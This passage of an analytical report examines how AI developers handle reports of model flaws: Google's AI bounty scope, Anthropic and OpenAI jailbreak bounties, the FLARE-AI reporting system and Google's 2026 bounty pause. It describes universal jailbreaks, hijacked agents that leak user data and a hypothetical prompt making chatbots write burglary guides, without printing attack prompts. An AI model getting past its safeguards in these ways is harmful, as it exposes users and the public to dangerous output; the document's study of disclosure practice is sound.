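Kotsovinos and Flynn explain what Google gains from in-product feedback, but they don't promise the sender a reply, payment, legal protection or an agreed publication date. A researcher might still get a reply, and their post doesn't forbid publication. But Google's terms prohibited jailbreaking when Longpre and colleagues examined them in 2024.

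Google could create a dedicated channel for reporting jailbreaks, as a middle option between a feedback button and a bounty. The channel could give researchers a named contact and a disclosure date even if Google never paid them. In 2023, Google already had a dedicated channel for reporting output that appears to be copyrighted.

### The 2023 pledge

Google's June 2023 pledge to reward research "around AI safety and security" sounded broader than the bounty that followed. Taken literally, it could include jailbreak research, which Google excluded that October.

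However, the pledge appeared in the announcement of Google's Secure AI Framework, a set of guidelines for protecting AI systems. The specific risks Google named there were all security risks, namely model theft, poisoned training data, prompt injection and the extraction of confidential information. Google may have used "safety and security" as a stock phrase. Richardson and Hansen similarly wrote in October that finding new vulnerabilities would make Google's products "even safer and more secure". The AI VRP falls short of the pledge's wording, but Google may never have intended to pay for harmful output.

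### Bounties that pay for safety flaws

Other companies have tried the format that Google rejects. Cattell and colleagues mention an early example from Twitter, which offered rewards for finding problems such as bias in its image-cropping algorithm.

When Anthropic announced a jailbreak bounty in August 2024, Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that no tech company had a formal process for paying researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot output. This seems to overlook an earlier programme, since Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* says the company had already been rewarding invited researchers for finding safety issues in its public models.

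Most of the later bounties target universal jailbreaks, which consistently get past a model's safeguards across many topics. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) applied the idea to biology and chemistry by challenging researchers to get ChatGPT agent to answer ten questions with a single prompt. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned a successor to that bounty into an ongoing private programme and doubled the top reward. The table compares five bounties. Its figure for the top reward in OpenAI's general safety bounty comes from Fixed Intel's copy of a SecurityWeek article.

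| Bounty | What it rewards | Top reward | Who can take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2024 | Universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas such as weapons of mass destruction and cybersecurity | $15,000 | Invited researchers |
| Anthropic, February 2025 | Jailbreaks that pass all eight levels of a set challenge | $20,000 | The public |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Universal jailbreaks concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | $25,000 | Invited researchers |
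| OpenAI safety bounty, March 2026 | Hijacked agents and other AI-specific abuse, but not general jailbreaks | $7,500 | The public |
| OpenAI biology bounty, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set biosafety challenge | $50,000 | Accepted applicants |

Anthropic has attracted researchers to test its AI safeguards. Its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* reports 183 active participants in the bounty that tested an early version of those safeguards. Anthropic's February 2025 jailbreak challenge drew 339 people, and the company paid four teams a total of $55,000, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*.

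The jailbreak bounties address part of Google's objection. The companies set the questions in advance, so staff can judge a claim by checking whether the entrant got the model to answer them, without studying trends across thousands of reports. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) bases rewards on verified jailbreaks rather than completed fixes.

But they work partly because they are so narrow. A pass-or-fail test for bias or bad mental health advice is much harder to write, since people disagree about which answers are wrong. The burglary guide would earn nothing from any of the five. Anthropic said it kept the May 2025 bounty invite-only so that it could give timely feedback, which suggests that Google's concern about speed is real.

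These bounties also do little for disclosure. OpenAI requires a nondisclosure agreement for its biology bounty, and according to the forum post, Anthropic does too and pays up to $35,000. Depending on its terms, such an agreement could stop a researcher from warning other developers about a jailbreak that might also work on their models, which is the kind of sharing Longpre and Appel want.

OpenAI's general safety bounty is the closest counterpart to the AI VRP. It accepts problems that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities, but many of its cases involve agents that take harmful actions or leak a user's data, which Google's bounty also covers. OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have specific remedies. "The goal of this program is to reward for bug fixes", the company wrote, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a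 new bug bounty*. So OpenAI still holds to its 2023 reasoning, with exceptions for a few dangerous subjects.

According to the forum post, OpenAI had rewarded only six reports in the safety bounty, and the average payment over the latest three months was $250. Its author thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust, but also considers low awareness and strict judging. The author dates the programme to July 2025, eight months before OpenAI announced it, so it is unclear what period the six rewards cover.

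Anthropic has also begun to sort jailbreaks by severity. After redeploying its Claude Fable 5 model in 2026, Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for reports of jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks, though its announcement mentions no reward. It also published a draft severity scale from 0 to 4, based on four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools?
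- How many different tasks does it work on?
- How easily can someone turn it into a working attack?
- How easily can an attacker find it?

In Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores zero, whatever the other answers. Google similarly excluded harmful answers that are already online in its 2023 rules. Anthropic's draft allows a higher rating when a jailbreak cannot be fixed soon, whereas Google gives the need for long-term work as a reason to handle content issues outside its bounty.

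## How AI flaw reports are handled in practice

Someone has to receive reports of AI flaws, check them and warn anyone else at risk, whichever flaws a company chooses to reward. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Elaine Zhu and 16 co-authors compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents (events that have already caused harm or broken a policy), then built their own.

Four of the 12 systems belong to AI developers: one to Google, one to Anthropic and two to OpenAI. Several others belong to security organisations such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps companies coordinate the disclosure of software vulnerabilities. Most of the rest are public collections such as the AI Incident Database. The researchers picked the most prominently discussed systems and included none from Microsoft or Meta, so their counts don't describe the whole industry.

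Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, mostly in North America and Europe. Academics were the largest group, at 14, and nine experts worked for AI developers. The experts commented on early prototypes of the new system, and security researchers tested it by reporting real flaws they had found earlier.

### Five problems

Many AI researchers didn't know which reporting channels existed or which suited a given flaw. They were also unsure what would happen to a report after they sent it, which depends heavily on the recipient. Only 3 of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports, while 9 offer a route to publication and 8 have some process for coordinating with other organisations.

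Scope also caused confusion. Some reporting systems accept only vulnerabilities and others only incidents, and OpenAI's two forms partly overlap. Organisations classify harms differently, which makes their data hard to combine.

The forms range from 7 to 53 fields. The shortest is the one OpenAI runs through Bugcrowd, and the longest is for MITRE ATLAS, a project that tracks attacks on AI systems. People who report flaws told the researchers they wanted short forms, while recipients wanted detailed ones. Developers need to know the model's version and how the user accessed it, for example through a website or another company's app, but most forms have a field only for the model's name.

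The researchers found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when the same flaw could plausibly affect the competitors' systems too. The fifth problem is that possessing AI-generated child sexual abuse material can be a crime even for someone who only wants to report it, and few reporting systems include instructions for this situation.

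The counts are fairly reliable because anyone can check them against the forms. The findings about what researchers know and what discourages them come from conversations, and the paper doesn't quantify them.

### Google's entry

The researchers examined Google's form on 20 January 2026, three months after the AI VRP opened, so unlike the 2025 proposals, their comparison covers the current programme. The table shows Google's entry beside five others.

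| System | Accepts | Anonymous reports | Required fields | Coordinates with others | Route to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google AI VRP | Vulnerabilities | No | 8–9 | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities | Yes | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities | No | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's content form | Safety incidents | No | 6–9 | No | No |
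| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities in any system | Yes | 13 | Yes | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | Flaws and incidents in any system | Yes | 7 | No | Yes |

Google's AI VRP covers more than vulnerabilities, since it also pays for reports of some kinds of abuse. Its form has more required fields than the other two developers' vulnerability forms, but it also collects more kinds of information than any other developer form in the study.

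Google does better than most on two of the five problems. Only Google and CERT/CC collect information on whether a flaw is already public or soon will be, which recipients of flaw reports called critical for deciding what to handle first. Google also directs people who find illegal content to its legal reporting channel. The study's comparison chart nonetheless doesn't mark Google as providing guidance on child sexual abuse material, perhaps because the guidance isn't part of the form.

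A system received a "yes" for coordination if it had either a process for sharing reports or a coordinated disclosure policy, so the "yes" doesn't show that Google has ever warned a competitor about a flaw.

OpenAI's content form is the only one of the four developer forms meant for harmful output, and it offers neither coordination nor a route to publication. The comparison doesn't include Google's in-product feedback, where Google wants people to report jailbreaks. Kotsovinos and Flynn defended that channel partly because it records the model version. Google's current bounty form leaves such details to an open text box, so they have a point, but Google could fix this by adding a field.

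### How FLARE-AI works

FLARE-AI implements the AI Flaw Report that Longpre and Appel described in 2025, and part of their plan for a Disclosure Coordination Center. Suppose the researcher whose prompt gets Gemini and two other chatbots to write burglary guides decides to use FLARE-AI.

1. The researcher answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A "yes" to the last question blocks the submission and brings up directions to the proper authorities. The other two answers determine the type of report. The burglary prompt, which has harmed nobody yet but could help a criminal, would presumably count as a vulnerability here, although Google would call it a content issue.
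2. The researcher selects the three chatbots and can leave contact details. The form then displays the policies that the output may have broken.
3. The researcher chooses the type of harm and rates its severity for individuals and for society separately, because subtle misinformation can be minor for one person and serious across millions. A description follows, with optional space for reproduction steps, success rates, evidence and publication plans. Only six fields are compulsory, out of as many as 30.
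4. FLARE-AI turns the answers into a file that other organisations' software can read, and converts it to the format that a given recipient uses.
5. The system suggests recipients, in this case the three developers and probably CERT/CC. The researcher can change the list, or download the file and send it independently. By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copy.

Much of the last step, delivering reports, doesn't work yet. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) released their reporting system as a demo on 1 July. They explained in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that it delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them.

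CERT/CC is the clearest case of adoption. FLARE-AI connects to VINCE, the platform on which CERT/CC handles software vulnerabilities, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. CERT/CC specialists will review incoming reports and, if they see reason to, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also assign a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability. An established organisation thus provides something close to what Longpre and Appel wanted from a Disclosure Coordination Center. But CERT/CC's own form accepts only vulnerabilities, so CERT/CC may not take up an ordinary jailbreak.

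Google had a small part in the project. One of the 49 experts and one of the 18 authors, Mark Jaycox, came from the company, and the paper lists Google among the developers that collaborated on the system. This collaboration doesn't commit Google to accepting FLARE-AI reports, and the launch post doesn't name the organisations that do. If the burglary report reached Google, it would fall outside the AI VRP.

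Nobody has yet shown that FLARE-AI improves how AI flaws are reported or handled. The trial sessions helped the researchers fix unclear terms and add missing "unknown" options, but *FLARE-AI* leaves its effects on reporting rates, triage and coordination to future research. Neither the launch post nor Carnegie Mellon's article gives the number of reports filed.

New reporting channels keep appearing. In August, the Linux Foundation presented SAFE, a platform for sharing AI incidents and near misses (Antipov, *Linux Foundation представила SAFE*, 2026). Unless such platforms exchange data, each one adds to the fragmentation that FLARE-AI is supposed to reduce.

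### Google's pause in October 2026

FLARE-AI is meant to make reporting easier, but reports had already become too easy to submit to Google's open-source bounty. That programme started in August 2022 and covers code that Google publishes, such as the programming language Go and the web framework Angular.

Google first tried stricter rules, according to *Google Has Shut Down Part of its Open Source Bounty Program* (Rudra, 2026). In March it demanded better evidence of memory corruption bugs in its two top tiers of projects. Researchers had to reproduce the bug through an existing Google testing tool or point to a fix the project had already accepted. In April Google stopped offering money or credit for product vulnerabilities in the two lower tiers.

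The pause followed on 1 October. Google blamed "a significant rise in automated submissions" (quoted in Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*) but gave no count, so outsiders can't tell how many reports arrived or how many were valid.

The pause covers bugs in the software itself. Google still accepts reports of weaknesses in how it builds and distributes the software, and it will process everything submitted before October. It also pays between $100 and $15,000 for patches that have stayed in a project for a month. That condition protects Google's reviewers, because a patch that lasts a month has already satisfied the people who maintain the code.

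The AI VRP appears to have stayed open. Google's announcement covered only the open-source bounty, and Poireault mentions no new restrictions on the AI VRP.

Other organisations have had the same problem. Arntz (2026) reports in *Google pauses open source bug bounty program after rise in AI submissions* that the curl project, which makes a data transfer tool, ended its bounty in early 2026 after poor and often AI-generated reports overwhelmed its small security team, and that Intel stopped paying for reports. Hale (2026) reports in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* that GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme in July.

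Arntz attributes the problem to AI making plausible reports easy to write while people still have to check them. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026), who once led the Go security team, argues that outside reports have lost much of their value because maintainers can run the same AI models themselves. They lack the time to work out which findings are real, and strangers can't help much with that.

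Google's results partly support this. Its PageBreak agent has found more than 500 cross-site scripting vulnerabilities in the company's web apps, according to Keverenge. These flaws let an attacker run code in a visitor's browser. But Valsorda is writing about software bugs. Whether developers' automated tests can replace outsiders who look for harmful output is a separate question, since outsiders may notice harms the developer never thought to test for.

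### Would a broader bounty survive the flood?

The pause gives Google a better argument against paying for jailbreaks than it had in 2025, but not a decisive one. Automated reports flooded a bounty that was already limited to security, so a narrow scope evidently doesn't keep them out.

Jailbreaks could still make the problem worse, because an AI model can rewrite one working prompt in thousands of ways, and a reviewer would have to decide which versions exploit the same weakness. Security researchers warned during the FLARE-AI consultation that reports with slightly different prompts or outputs could flood the system. They suggested software that compares reports by meaning instead of looking for exact matches. The paper's summary of major design changes doesn't include such a check.

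In one respect, jailbreaks should be easier to verify than software bugs. Google could automatically run a submitted prompt 100 times and count how often it works. Staff would still have to judge whether the output was dangerous enough to matter, which is harder to automate.

A standard form alone won't stop bad reports, since a language model can fill in six fields as easily as it can write an email. The form helps most with valid reports, which staff can sort and forward faster when the details are in predictable places. To filter out invalid ones, the recipient needs evidence it can check quickly. Google came to this conclusion when it revised its Chrome and Android bounties, and it now prefers short reports "containing only a reproducer and the necessary artifacts", according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. A reproducer is a file or program that triggers the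 bug.

For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent may be a session identifier, which the developer can use to look up a conversation in its own logs. Staff who find the burglary guide among Gemini's logged replies know that the output is real before they try the prompt. FLARE-AI has an optional field for this identifier. Google could make it compulsory, but the identifier would probably reveal the researcher's account. People who fear suspension would have good reason not to report, unless Google promised a technical safe harbor.

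Sending one report to several companies can also multiply the work. Suppose 1,000 reports arrive, only 50 are valid, and each report takes half an hour to check. One developer would need 500 hours to check them all, and three developers who each received every report would need 1,500 hours in total. If CERT/CC checked the reports first and forwarded only the valid ones to the three developers, the total would be 575 hours, including 500 hours of work by CERT/CC. A coordination centre therefore saves the most work when it screens reports as well as passing them on, but the screening needs funding.

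Google could also accept jailbreak reports without paying for them, much as Intel now does with security bugs. This would remove the financial motive for mass submissions and still give researchers somewhere to report jailbreaks. But it might not stop poor reports. In April, Google withdrew credit as well as money from its lower open-source tiers, which suggests it thought recognition alone could attract them.

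If Google did want to pay, it could limit the bounty to the most serious cases. The nonprofit research lab Transluce draws such a line in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which covers flaws it finds in its own evaluations. It treats a small minority of weaknesses in a model's safeguards, including universal jailbreaks, like security vulnerabilities. These must be reproducible, give malicious users meaningful help, and have a specific, feasible fix. Transluce classes most other problems with a model's conduct as behavioural flaws. A bounty on those terms probably wouldn't cover the burglary guide, and it would leave Google far fewer reports to pay for, though people could still flood it with false claims.
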